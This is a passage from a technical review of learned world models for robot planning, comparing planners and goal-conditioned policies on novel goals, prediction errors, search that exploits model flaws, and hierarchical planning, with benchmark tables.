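*Planning as Descent* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2025) searches at test time without a model that predicts the effect of an action. Instead, a trained network assigns an energy to a whole sequence of future latent states, given the recent past, the goal and a number that indicates how soon the agent should arrive. The energy is low if the sequence is plausible and reaches the goal on time. The planner starts with 768 random sequences and moves each one two steps in the direction that lowers its energy. It then picks one of the five with the lowest energy, with a preference for early arrival, and an inverse dynamics model supplies the action.

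The network learns from relabelled goals, so a start-goal pair missing from the data is as new to it as to a policy. More search can find a lower-energy sequence, but it can't correct an energy that is wrong for the new pair.

The tests used two OGBench datasets in which a robot arm moves a single cube. One contains scripted demonstrations that nearly always succeed but cover few situations. The other contains noisy, inefficient movements that cover many more. The table gives success rates in per cent for the planner and the three policies most relevant here. GCIVL is a relative of GCIQL that learns only state values.

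| Method | Narrow demonstrations | Broad, noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Planning as Descent | 95 | 98 |
| GCIQL | 68 | 99 |
| GCIVL | 53 | 71 |
| GCBC | 6 | 8 |

The planner led by 27 points on the narrow data, but GCIQL matched it on the broad data without search. The test goals were only mildly novel, since they were random cube positions within five types of movement, and data with good coverage was enough for a policy to reach them.

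Vélez García and colleagues took the policies' results from the OGBench benchmark rather than retraining the policies. The policies had 1 million training updates and the planner had 200,000, so by that measure the comparison seems to favor the policies. But the networks differ, each planner update takes more computation, and the planner needs about 100 milliseconds per action at test time. Its lead on the narrow data also depended on constant replanning. When the arm carried out four actions before replanning, success fell to 64% after training on the narrow data but stayed at 90% after training on the broad data.

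Successful attempts were also shorter after training on the broad data, averaging 63 steps compared with 78 after training on the demonstrations. The planner could apparently combine pieces of inefficient movements into routes faster than the demonstrations, as one would expect from planning, even with a goal-conditioned energy.

### Policies that imagine the way to the goal

DreamZero, the video-and-action model described earlier, is another mixed case, because it takes the instruction as an input. Its lead over vision-language-action models is evidence that learning to predict the future helps a robot with new tasks. The comparison doesn't test whether a robot can use a goal function supplied only at test time.

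*Act2Goal* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to goal images. Its "goal-conditioned world model" is a video network with 1.6 billion parameters that receives the current image and the goal image and generates frames in between. A smaller network turns the features of these frames into actions. The system doesn't compare alternative plans or score their outcomes, and the video network can't predict what a different action would lead to because it doesn't take actions as input. Act2Goal is thus a goal-conditioned policy that bases its actions on generated intermediate frames, which is also how Zhou and colleagues describe it.

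They tested it on a real robot in three tasks. In the writing task, the new goals were words absent from the 200 used in training. In the dessert task, they were new styles of dessert surrounded by distracting objects, and in the insertion task, they involved a drink bottle instead of a metal part. The table shows success rates on familiar goals and then on new ones. The other system is a version of π0.5 that accepts goal images and was trained on the same goal-conditioned data.

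| Task | π0.5 with goal images | Act2Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Writing words | 58% / 30% | 93% / 90% |
| Arranging desserts | 68% / 45% | 75% / 48% |
| Inserting an object | 25% / 8% | 45% / 30% |

Act2Goal was ahead in every test, but its lead on new goals ranged from 60 points in writing to 3 points with the desserts. Imagining the steps to a goal probably helps most when the task is long and its parts are familiar, as with a new word made of known letters. It may help less when a robot has trouble recognising an unusual dessert.

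This version of π0.5 is the only other system in the test that had the same goal-conditioned pretraining. Without that pretraining, π0.5 succeeded on 20% of the new words and 5% of the new desserts, and never inserted the bottle. So the additional data account for part of the difference between Act2Goal and the weaker systems. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared Act2Goal only with systems that lacked this pretraining. Act2Goal averaged 65% on four easy tasks, against 28% for π0.5, and 21% on the hard versions, against 15%. On one hard task, moving a can, π0.5 did better, with 42% against Act2Goal's 13%.

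Act2Goal predicts the near future in closely spaced frames and the rest of the route to the goal in a few widely spaced ones. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a version that predicts only a fixed stretch ahead. When writing new words of up to three letters, the full system succeeded 93% of the time and the reduced one 60%. On new words of seven letters or more, the success rates were 88% and 0%. Both versions generated future frames, but the long words required frames that extended far enough to connect the next stroke with the finished word.

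Act2Goal can also practise on a new goal by relabelling its own attempts and training on them, with no rewards or human corrections. In the insertion task, this raised success from 30% to 90%. The method needs attempts that at least make meaningful contact with the object, and Zhou and colleagues don't expect it to teach a robot an entirely new skill, such as closing a zip.

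## Whether the world model stays accurate when the goal changes

The second premise is that the learned model predicts the dynamics accurately wherever the agent goes in pursuit of a new goal. This doesn't follow from the first, because the demonstrators who produced the data had their own goals, which determined which actions they took in which states. Those goals can affect the model's predictions through the data, even though the model has no goal input.

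### Predicting the demonstrator instead of the action

Suppose a point moves along a line, one unit left or right per step, and a block stands at position 5. Every demonstrator walked towards the block, so the recordings contain only rightward moves from positions below 5 and leftward moves from positions above it. Two models fit these recordings perfectly:

- x′ = x + a, where the action a is +1 or −1.
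- x′ = x + 1 below the block and x′ = x − 1 above it, whatever a is.

For a leftward move from position 3, the first model predicts 2 and the second predicts 4. If the new goal is position 0, the second model predicts the same outcome for every plan, so the planner has no basis for choosing one.

Nam and colleagues give the general form. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true dynamics and π(a | s) the demonstrators' behaviour. The next states in the recordings then follow

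T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s).

A model that ignores actions predicts the same next-state distribution, T^π(s′ | s), whatever action the planner supplies. If the demonstrators always took the same action in a given state and the dynamics are deterministic, this model makes no errors on the training data.

When demonstrators vary their actions, a model that ignores the action predicts less accurately, but the added error can be small. If 5% of the moves from position 3 go left, the best prediction that ignores the action has a mean squared error of 0.19. If half go left, the error is 1, so training pushes the model much more strongly towards using the action.

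In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) measure how much better a model predicts the next state when it knows the action. They prove that this improvement can't exceed I(A; S′ | S), the mutual information between the action and the next state given the current state. At position 3, this bound is 1 bit if half the moves go left, 0.29 bits if 5% do, and zero if none do.

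Bateman and colleagues conclude that the data limit how well any model can respond to actions. Their theorem is narrower, because both sides of the inequality refer to the same distribution of states and actions. No test on one-sided data can show whether a model uses the action, but the model may still have learned x′ = x + a, which is correct for unrecorded moves too. Bateman and colleagues acknowledge that suitable built-in assumptions could let a model extrapolate to such moves.

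### AnyGoal

Nam and colleagues built AnyGoal to test this kind of extrapolation. It has four base tasks: the two rooms, Push-T, inserting a peg into a slot with a jointed arm (Insert-Peg), and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). The models train only on goal-directed recordings of a base task. Eight variants then keep the dynamics and change the goal:

- **TR-Route**: follow a bent route through the two rooms instead of heading for the door.
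- **Avoid-T**, **Stack-T** and **Antigoal**: go to a corner without touching the T-shaped block, lay the block across the target so that the two form a plus, or push it away from the target.
- **Avoid-Peg** and **Extract-Peg**: move the arm around the box without touching the peg, or pull the peg out and put it elsewhere.
- **Cube-Hop** and **Cube-Diagonal**: move the gripper but not the cube, or grip the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces.

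All eight test unseen combinations. The positions, angles and actions each passed the familiarity checks, some narrowly. In TR-Route, for example, 95.7% of the actions met the density check, just above the 95% threshold.

Of the five world models, LeWorldModel, the Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict encodings, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate images. Three other networks receive the true state instead of images, which helps to separate prediction errors from perception errors. All eight use the same cross-entropy search. The table shows planning success in per cent, with base tasks in bold and a range for the three true-state predictors.

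| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two rooms** | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 99–100 |
| TR-Route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| **Push-T** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 89–93 |
| Avoid-T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 99–100 |
| Stack-T | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 54–71 |
| Antigoal | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 76–81 |
| **Insert-Peg** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 71–74 |
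| Avoid-Peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 81–92 |
| Extract-Peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17–25 |
| **Cube** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 21–30 |
| Cube-Hop | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 58–95 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 11–19 |

Success fell from 84.7% on Push-T to 27.3% on Avoid-T for LeWorldModel, from 74.0% to 11.3% for DINO-WM, and from 43.3% to zero for DriftWorld, even though Avoid-T should be easy because the agent only has to move through empty space. Only the Sensorimotor World Model's success rate held steady, at about 85%.

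The true-state predictors reached 99% to 100% on Avoid-T after training on the same one-sided demonstrations. So one-sided data doesn't force a model to ignore actions, and the other models' failures must be related to images. The encoder may misrepresent an unfamiliar image, or the predictor may learn a shortcut from image features that it doesn't learn from coordinates.

AnyGoal shows that planners can fail on goals whose parts are all familiar. Nam and colleagues didn't test any goal-conditioned policy, so their results don't show whether one trained on the same recordings would do better or worse.

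### Free movement and contact

With the true state as input, the predictors planned at least as well as in the base task on the four variants without contact, but worse on the four that require it. The largest drop was on Extract-Peg, from over 70% to between 17% and 25%.

When the agent moves freely, an action has roughly the same effect everywhere, so a model that has learned what a 2-pixel step to the left does in one part of the square can apply it in another. When the agent pushes the block, the block's motion depends jointly on where the agent touches it, the direction of the push and how the block is turned. A model that has learned the effects of familiar combinations of these may still mispredict the effect of a new one.

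Some of the drop may be because the variants are harder tasks. Nobody trained a model on recordings of the variants, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a planner with such a model could do. But the predictions also got worse. Over 25 steps, the true-state predictors' error was 4 to 34 times as high on Extract-Peg as on Insert-Peg, and 22 to 159 times as high on Stack-T as on Push-T. The 159-fold ratio overstates the problem, because that predictor's error on Push-T was only 0.0002.

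### When prediction and planning disagree

In TR-Route, all five world models predicted 25 steps ahead more accurately than in the base task, but three of them planned worse. LeWorldModel fell from 89% to 81%, DriftWorld from 90% to 73% and IRASim from 76% to 62%. Only the agent's position varies, and the positions are familiar, so unfamiliar images can't explain the drop. Nam and colleagues suggest that the learned encodings distort differences that planning relies on, which would be a fault in how plans are scored rather than in the predicted dynamics.

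The opposite happened in Cube-Hop, where one true-state predictor's error was 32 times as high as in the base task, yet its success rate rose from 30% to 95%. Another's error was 181 times as high, and its success rate rose from 21% to 58%. In open space, many routes lead to the goal and the planner needs only one that works, so it can tolerate errors in the details of its predictions.

DriftWorld's failure on Avoid-T is more worrying because its success fell to zero even though its prediction error over a single block of five actions was 29% lower than on Push-T. The error is averaged over all pixels, so it barely changes when the model puts a small agent in the wrong place. A low average error is therefore only weak evidence for the second premise, and a high one doesn't disprove it.

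### A test of whether the model uses the action

To look for ignored actions directly, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed and changed the action. For a recorded state s with action a, they fed LeWorldModel a fixed set of alternatives, such as nine moves spread over a grid, and measured the average change in its internal representation φ:

S(s) = average over alternatives a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖.

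The model reacts less to the supplied action in states where the goal constrained the demonstrators most. In Push-T, for example, the agent nearly always approaches the block before pushing it, and the model reacts less in the states where this pattern is strongest.

The pattern fits the formula for action-ignoring models, but it is a correlation. Low sensitivity to actions can also be correct, since a point pressed against a wall stays put under many different actions. Establishing the cause would require changing the demonstrators' habits in the data and checking whether sensitivity also changed.

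### Predicting and preventing hallucination

A world model can also produce a convincing future that is wrong, which researchers call hallucination. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and distinguished three kinds:

- **Perceptual hallucination** occurs before the model predicts anything. An unfamiliar maze may come out of the encoder and decoder with the walls of a training maze.
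- **Ignored actions** leave the prediction nearly unchanged when the action changes. Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among the examples in a batch, and count them as ignored if the error rises by less than 10%.
- **Scene divergence** is a physically impossible event during a rollout, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Three proposed warning signals need no labels or extra training. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the result is from the original prediction. The second measures how much the prediction still changes in the later stages of denoising, and the third measures how much predictions differ between random seeds. Each signal is divided by the typical amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three. On 9,000 sequences held out from the training tasks, each signal had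 a rank correlation with rollout quality of about 0.8 in magnitude.

Hansen and Wang then reduced the errors by improving the training data's coverage of the tasks. They sampled every task equally often, instead of every frame, which improved the rollouts and made the model more sensitive to actions. They also collected 50 trajectories for each of ten tasks absent from training and trained the model further on them. The table gives the planning score on those ten tasks, from 0 to 1.

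| Additional data for the ten unseen tasks | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen for a high warning signal | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Adding data from random actions gave worse results than adding no data, so more data doesn't always help. The differences are uncertain because each score averages only three episodes per task. These tasks involved new environments as well as new goals.

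Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. Coverage evidently matters, but AnyGoal suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model learned from the same task recordings, yet one succeeded on 27% of Avoid-T and the other on 85%.

*MEND* (2026) reports a similar problem in latent world models, where hallucination has a larger effect in longer rollouts. The errors were concentrated in a small part of each prediction, and *MEND* tries to find and correct that part without retraining the model.

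### How search finds the model's errors

A model that is right about nearly every plan can still lead a planner to choose a bad one, because the planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome. Suppose it has 300 candidates, of which one ends 2 pixels from the goal and the rest end far away. The model is right about all of them except one of the distant plans, which it predicts will end exactly on the goal, so the planner picks that one. Offline Q-learning has the same weakness.

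In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect by executing the planner's current plan after every iteration of the search. In Wall, a navigation task with a door between two rooms, DINO-WM's plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the outcome the model predicted kept getting closer to the goal. After 30 iterations, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one iteration had solved.

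They repeated the test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and found that long searches often do harm, but not always. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

Much of the Wall result comes from a faulty dataset. The point moves twice as far in the recorded images as in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and the search exploited the discrepancy by choosing oversized actions. After further training on corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82%. The faulty data doesn't explain the losses elsewhere, such as the 16% with LeWorldModel on Cube.

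All these tests used the ordinary goals of each task. A new goal could make the problem worse by sending the search into combinations that the training data covers poorly, but Tian and colleagues didn't test this. Nam and colleagues' planner also ran 30 iterations and carried out 25 actions before taking a new observation, so some of the failures in AnyGoal may come from the planner exploiting the model's errors.

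The warning signals that Tian and colleagues tried were little help in catching bad plans. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall at telling failed plans from successful ones, and no novelty score did better than 0.63 on either task. Hansen and Wang's signals looked far more useful, but they tested them on recorded action sequences. A search, by contrast, selects plans because their predicted futures look good, which removes much of the evidence that something is wrong.

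Averaging more predictions for each plan does not help either. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) points out that this reduces the random variation in a plan's score but not its bias.

Replanning does help. When Tian and colleagues stopped each search on Wall after 10 iterations and allowed a second plan, success reached 88%. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) predict only one step ahead before each action, so errors can't build up over a rollout. A second network, trained on pairs of observations from the same exploration, estimates which predicted step makes reaching the goal more likely. However, that network takes the goal as an input, and it hasn't been trained on goals unlike anything in the exploration data.

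### Collecting or reweighting data

The most direct remedy is to record the missing actions. Duan, Mao and Zhu (2024), in *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation*, point out that a model trained only on stacking blocks is unlikely to predict unstacking correctly. Their method, MUN, picks states where the recorded actions differ most, which tend to be turning points such as closing or opening the gripper. It sends the agent from one such state to another in either direction, so the data include moves backwards along old trajectories and between trajectories. Duan and colleagues use the resulting model to train a goal-conditioned policy, not to plan.

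Bateman and colleagues choose what to record with a reward for informative actions:

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log β(a | s) + log ρ(s) − log d(s).

Here q is the probability of the action given the states before and after it, and β is how common the action already is in that state. The difference between their terms is large for an action that is rare but has a recognisable effect. In the line example, where 5% of moves go left, these two terms give 3.0 for a leftward move from position 3 and 0.05 for a rightward move. The other two terms favour states that matter for the test (ρ) but are rare in the data (d).

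In Push-T, a world model trained on 3,000 demonstrations and 500 episodes collected this way predicted the position of the robot's tip as well as one trained on 300,000 demonstrations. Adding 500 episodes of random actions or of several other kinds of exploration brought no consistent gain. Bateman and colleagues suspect that these episodes form isolated clusters of data, far from anything the demonstrations cover.

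A longer test also scored the block's position, using recordings of two policies, and which model did better depended on the goal. On recordings of a weak policy imitating the original task, the model with the 500 extra episodes scored 0.34 and the one with 300,000 demonstrations scored 0.22. On recordings of a policy that pushes the block away, much like Antigoal, the model with the extra episodes scored 0.17 and the other 0.20. The informative data helped most near the original behaviour. Both tests measured predictions, so they don't show how much planning would improve.

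If nobody can collect more data, training can give rare actions more weight. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* describes a weight of ν(a | s) / π(a | s), where ν gives every action the same probability. If 5% of moves go left and the rest go right, each leftward move gets a weight of 10 and each rightward move about 0.5. Reweighting can't help if the data contains no leftward moves.

### Making the model account for the action

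The Sensorimotor World Model tackles the problem in training. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, add the error of an inverse dynamics model h to the training loss:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ ‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖², averaged over the data.

The second part, which Sobal and colleagues also use, forces the encoder to keep whatever reveals the action. Here it is also the only safeguard against the encoder giving every input the same encoding. In a test with a single movable dot, the encoder had 64 dimensions but used essentially two, which matched the dot's horizontal and vertical position. When a second dot moved at random, the encoder left it out.

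This may be why the model kept performing well on Avoid-T, though it also received one past frame, while the others received three. On Stack-T it fell from 85% to 32%, so the extra loss didn't solve the problem of predicting contact. The extra loss also can't help when the data is completely one-sided. If the demonstrators always moved right from position 3, h can predict "right" from the first encoding without using the second.

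Leaving out what the agent can't control is risky when goals change, because a later goal may be to avoid that second dot. *CF-JEPA* (2026) instead uses the inverse loss to split the encoding into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and reports better robustness than the standard version.

Tian and colleagues apply inverse dynamics during the search. A small network infers the actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions don't match. Their world models predict one state for every five actions, and many five-action sequences connect the same two states, so the network infers only the sum of the actions. The penalty raised success from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, with at most 3.1% more planning time. Where the search had already been reliable, the penalty brought no significant gain and sometimes lowered success, as on Push-T with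 another model, where success fell from 67% to 52%.

The check works when a bad plan doesn't match its own predicted future, but it can't fix a model that ignores the action. In the line example, such a model predicts a step from 3 to 4 whatever the plan is. The network infers a rightward move from this prediction, so the planner penalises the leftward move that the new goal requires.

### Penalising uncertainty

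Another approach is to train several models and subtract their disagreement from the score:

J′(τ) = J(τ) − λ × disagreement(τ).

Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors with different starting weights. Such models may make different predictions where the data don't determine the outcome, so the penalty steers the planner away from those cases. On Wall, it raised success from 39% to 61%, a smaller gain than with the read-back check.

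The penalty has two drawbacks for new goals. All the models learn from the same recordings, so they can agree on a wrong answer, for example by ignoring the same action. And if the only route to a new goal passes through an unfamiliar combination, the penalty discourages that route, much as pessimistic value learning can confine a policy to its data.

### When familiar parts are enough

Nam and colleagues also make exact their argument that a combination can be new while every input that matters is familiar. They divide the dynamics into regimes r, such as free movement, contact and grasping, and suppose that within each regime the next value of factor k depends on only a few inputs uₖ:

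zₖ,ₜ₊₁ = Tₖ,ᵣ(uₖ,ₜ).

This is the sparse-mechanism condition. Each uₖ must also stay within the values that training covered for that factor and regime. If the model has learned each mechanism with an error of at most εₖ on those values, its error on the new combination is at most

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²).

When the agent in Push-T moves freely, its next position depends on only four of the seven numbers that describe the state and action. During a push, the block's next position can depend on all seven, so the recordings have to cover far more combinations. This matches the difference between free movement and contact in the true-state results.

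The guarantee holds only if the model identifies the regime and learns the right mechanisms, and ordinary training doesn't ensure either. Even if the block's angle doesn't affect the true dynamics in free movement, a network may use it because it helped predict the demonstrator's next move. The bound also covers only a single prediction, so errors can still grow over a rollout. Nam and colleagues present the condition as an illustration and haven't built a model that enforces it.

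On the line, the condition fails if the mechanism's inputs are position and action, because the recordings never pair position 3 with a leftward move. It holds if the model predicts displacement from the action alone, because the demonstrators did move left on the far side of the block. Such a model would predict the new move correctly without more data, but because it ignores position, it would also predict that the point can move through walls.

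## Whether the score and the search lead to the goal

A planner can fail even when its predictions are accurate, because a wall can make both the third and fourth premises false. The third premise is that a plan with a better score brings the agent closer to what the user wants, and the fourth is that the search finds a good plan in time.

### Eight pixels apart and 33 steps away

Suppose a thin wall runs along x = 32 between the two rooms, with a door at y = 10. The point is at (28, 50) and the goal is at (36, 50), directly across the wall. The encoding is the point's position, and the predictions are perfect. The planner scores each ten-step plan by how close its last position is to the goal.

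| Position | Straight-line distance to the goal | Distance left to travel |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (28, 50) | 8.0 | 80.4 |
| Ten steps later, against the wall, (32, 50) | 4.0 | 80.2 |
| Ten steps later, on the way to the door, (30.4, 25.6) | 25.0 | 55.9 |

The planner pushes the point against the wall and keeps it there, because each new round of planning ranks the plans the same way. A plan that goes through the door scores better only if it ends less than 4 pixels from the goal, and getting that close takes at least 32 steps.

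Learned encodings have the same problem. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, linked recorded frames into a graph and counted the hops from each frame to a goal. They then took two neighbours of a frame, one nearer the goal than the other, and checked whether the nearer one also had the smaller latent distance to the goal. With LeWorldModel in the two-room task, it did 99% of the time one hop from the goal, but 50% of the time six hops away, no better than guessing. In a medium-sized maze, accuracy fell from 99% to 59%. Distances between raw pixels became uninformative about as quickly as distances between V-JEPA 2's features, so a better image encoder probably won't solve the problem.

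In that maze, a goal 200 steps away was about 34 hops away. LeWorldModel reached 13% of the goals at that distance, and only 48% of its decisions left the agent closer to the goal.

### Models that predict well and plan badly

Models with similar prediction errors can also differ in how well they plan. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether this depends on how clearly the encoding shows an action's effect. They froze each world model and trained a small network to infer the action from the encodings of the images before and after it. If two actions change the encoding in nearly the same way, the network can't tell them apart, and the planner's score will barely differ between them. Across a set of models for the Cube task, the rank correlation with planning success was 0.81 for the network's error and 0.50 for the ordinary prediction loss, with signs set so that a positive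 correlation means lower error goes with better planning.

Chen and colleagues then trained a second network on the models' predicted transitions and tested each network on the other's data. For some models, the second network easily identified the action from predicted transitions but failed on real ones. The predictor receives the action as an input, so its output can contain a trace of the action that doesn't appear in real images.

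Training a model so that actions can be recovered from real transitions raised success on Cube from 74% to 84%. Using predicted transitions instead raised it only to 78%, and using both gave 84%. In the two-room task, using real transitions raised success from 87% to 92% but hardly changed the error in recovering actions, so something else may explain that gain.

The planner can still get stuck at the wall even when actions can be recovered from the encoding. This happens when the encoding is the point's position, which reveals every unobstructed move exactly. Measuring how well actions can be recovered shows whether a score could distinguish between them, but not whether the score ranks them by progress.

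### Scores that count steps

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a method called RC-aux to LeWorldModel. RC-aux trains an extra output, R(z, z′, h), to predict whether the agent can get from state z to state z′ within h steps. The labels come from recorded trajectories. If z′ occurs 12 steps after z, the pair counts as reachable for h = 15 and unreachable for h = 8. Pairs from different trajectories always count as unreachable.

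During planning, the latent distance to the goal is multiplied by

max(m, 1 − λR),

where m is a small minimum and R is the highest estimate, at any point along the plan, that the goal is reachable in the steps that remain. With λ = 0.85, a plan with distance 10 and R = 0.9 gets a cost of 2.35. It beats a plan with distance 6 and R = 0.1, whose cost is 5.49.

RC-aux also trains the model on predictions several steps ahead. Success rose from 52.8% to 83.6% on the Wall task and from 88.8% to 98.0% in the two-room task, but Push-T showed no gain. Li and colleagues also tested the two parts of the training separately, planning with the ordinary latent distance. On Wall, success was 69.6% with multi-step prediction alone and 60.0% with reachability alone, so better predictions contributed more than a better encoding of distance. In the two-room task, the better encoding of distance contributed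 more.

In the example with the wall, R wouldn't change the planner's choice. The goal is 33 steps away and the planner looks only ten steps ahead, so a correct R would be close to zero for every plan. The labels are also a problem for new goals. A start and a goal from different trajectories form an unseen pairing, and RC-aux trains on such pairs as if no route connected them.

Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, train a world model that doesn't have to predict the next state at all. It only has to predict states with the right value. If the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step before it reaches the goal, and a recording reaches that goal d steps later, the value is

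V = −(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, this value is −9.6 when the goal is 10 steps away and −63 when it is 100 steps away. Training compares the value of each predicted latent state with this number, so it doesn't penalize a prediction that is far from the true encoding if the prediction's value is right.

On 17 OGBench datasets with physical states as input, VPFlow averaged 63.2% success, compared with 32.9% for GCIQL, the best of the five policies. On 13 datasets with images, it averaged 37.6%, compared with 27.5% for the best policy, CRL. Hu and Xu also trained a version to match the next encoding instead. Its prediction error was between ten and a hundred million times smaller, but it was no more successful on any of the four datasets tested, and on one its success fell from 78% to 28%.

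On another of the four, success fell from 79% to zero because the encoder collapsed, giving different images nearly the same encoding. LeWorldModel has a safeguard against collapse that this version lacked. So the experiment shows that low prediction error doesn't guarantee good planning, but not that planners can generally do without state prediction. A model trained only on the value of reaching states may also discard information that another goal function needs, such as whether the robot has touched a strip of floor.

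### Outcomes that nobody wanted

A planner can satisfy a goal function in a way the user never intended. With a formula, this usually happens because the user left something out. With a goal image, the encoding determines how much each part of the picture counts.

Sakib and colleagues measured these weights on nine robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark. Moving only the hand by 5 cm added 2.6 to 14 times as much latent distance as leaving only the object off target. If the ratio is 10, a plan that matches the arm to the goal picture but ignores the object has a distance of 1, while a plan that places the object perfectly but leaves the hand 5 cm away has a distance of 10. The planner chooses the plan with the smaller distance and leaves the object where it is.

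Planning with this score solved none of 72 episodes when the simulator supplied exact predictions, so wrong dynamics can't explain the failure. The features contained the object's location, since a simple linear readout could recover it, but the distance gave it too little weight.

One remedy is to decode the physical quantities from the latent state and score them directly. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) trains a decoder for this and adds a second term to LeWorldModel's latent distance. The term measures how far the decoded quantities are from those of the goal over the last two predicted steps. The resulting planner, LEAP, averaged 94.8% on four tasks, compared with 77.5% for LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method.

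Most of LEAP's gain over the standard planner came from changes other than the decoded term. LEAP also refines its plans with gradients, starts from a learned guess and keeps actions within the allowed range. In a smaller test, the standard planner averaged 77.0%, LEAP without the decoded term 91.0% and the full version 96.5%. The decoded term helped at a weight of 10, but at 1 or 3 the average was lower than without it, mainly because of one task.

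LEAP needs the goal as a list of numbers, which a user may not have. But with a decoder, the user can also write a goal function that scores only the object and ignores the arm.

### When more search gives worse plans

Suppose one random plan in 20 reaches the goal, and one in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the goal function and scores better than any plan that does reach it. The planner draws plans at random and keeps the one with the best score. With 10 candidates, it succeeds 40% of the time, and most failures happen because no candidate reaches the goal. With 100 candidates, it succeeds 90% of the time. With 1,000, it succeeds only 37% of the time, because the candidates usually include one that exploits the flaw.

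Pham and Bera give one example of this on Push-T. The cross-entropy method found a plan with a latent cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 of the expert's actions, but the plan's largest action was 2.32 times as large as the expert's. The cause could be the score, the predictions or both.

Across 30 datasets, Hu and Xu's policy succeeded 28.0% of the time without search. Searching over raw actions with the cross-entropy method reduced this to 10.0%. VPFlow raised success to 52.1% by searching instead over the random noise that the policy turns into actions, which keeps the candidates close to recorded behaviour.

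*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) isolated the effect of a single planning round. The experiment covered 16 cases, pairing each of eight Push-T scenes with two related versions of LeWorldModel. A small network improved each plan through repeated updates. In every case, the agent first carried out the same ten commands. Chen then gave the next planning round 4, 8 or 12 updates and every later round 8, so any difference in outcome had to come from that one round.

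| Updates in the one round that varied | Tasks solved | Total planning and encoding time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 of 16 | 56 s |
| 8 | 8 of 16 | 62 s |
| 12 | 7 of 16 | 68 s |

The extra updates changed the outcome in only two cases, both from success to failure, even though the chosen plans had much better scores. With one model, the chosen plan's score (lower is better) fell from 19.7 with 4 updates to 10.3 with 8. With the other, it fell from 21.7 with 8 updates to 7.5 with 12.

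Both cases come from the same scene, so this is evidence that extra planning can do harm, but not of how often it does. Chen lists wrong predictions, a misleading distance and later decisions among the possible causes, and doesn't claim that the result generalises.

More search can also help a little, but it can't make up for a score that gives almost no direction. In the medium maze, Sakib and colleagues doubled the planning horizon and more than tripled the number of candidates, yet the planner's success rate on goals 200 steps away rose only from 13% to 28%.

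### Greedy plans and too many sequences

The point at the wall is in a greedy trap, where every short plan that begins a working route scores worse than staying put. Robot arms meet such traps in ordinary tasks. To move a cup, for example, the hand may first have to move away from its position in the goal image. The V-JEPA 2 planner could pick up and place objects when it was given images of intermediate steps, but it never succeeded with only the final image in the tests in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026).

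Looking further ahead would free the point, since a 33-step plan can reach the goal. But each extra step multiplies the number of possible plans, and good ones quickly become rare. Suppose a third of the moves at each step keep a plan on course. Then one in 243 random five-step plans stays on course throughout, and a batch of 300 has a 71% chance of containing at least one. At ten steps, only one plan in 59,049 stays on course, and the chance falls to 0.5%.

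The cross-entropy method does better than random sampling because it builds on partly successful plans. This works only if the score rewards partial progress, which it doesn't do at the wall. Prediction errors also build up over longer plans. Most of the solutions therefore keep the plans short and give the planner a nearer target.

### Planning at two speeds

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* adds a second world model that predicts far ahead in a single step. Its actions are short codes (four numbers each on the real robot arm), and each code summarises a sequence of ordinary actions. One planner searches over these codes for a route to the goal. The first state on that route becomes the target for a second planner, which uses the ordinary world model to choose ordinary actions.

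| Task | Ordinary planner | Planner with two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup (real arm) | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a box (real arm) | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer (real arm) | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Unseen mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |

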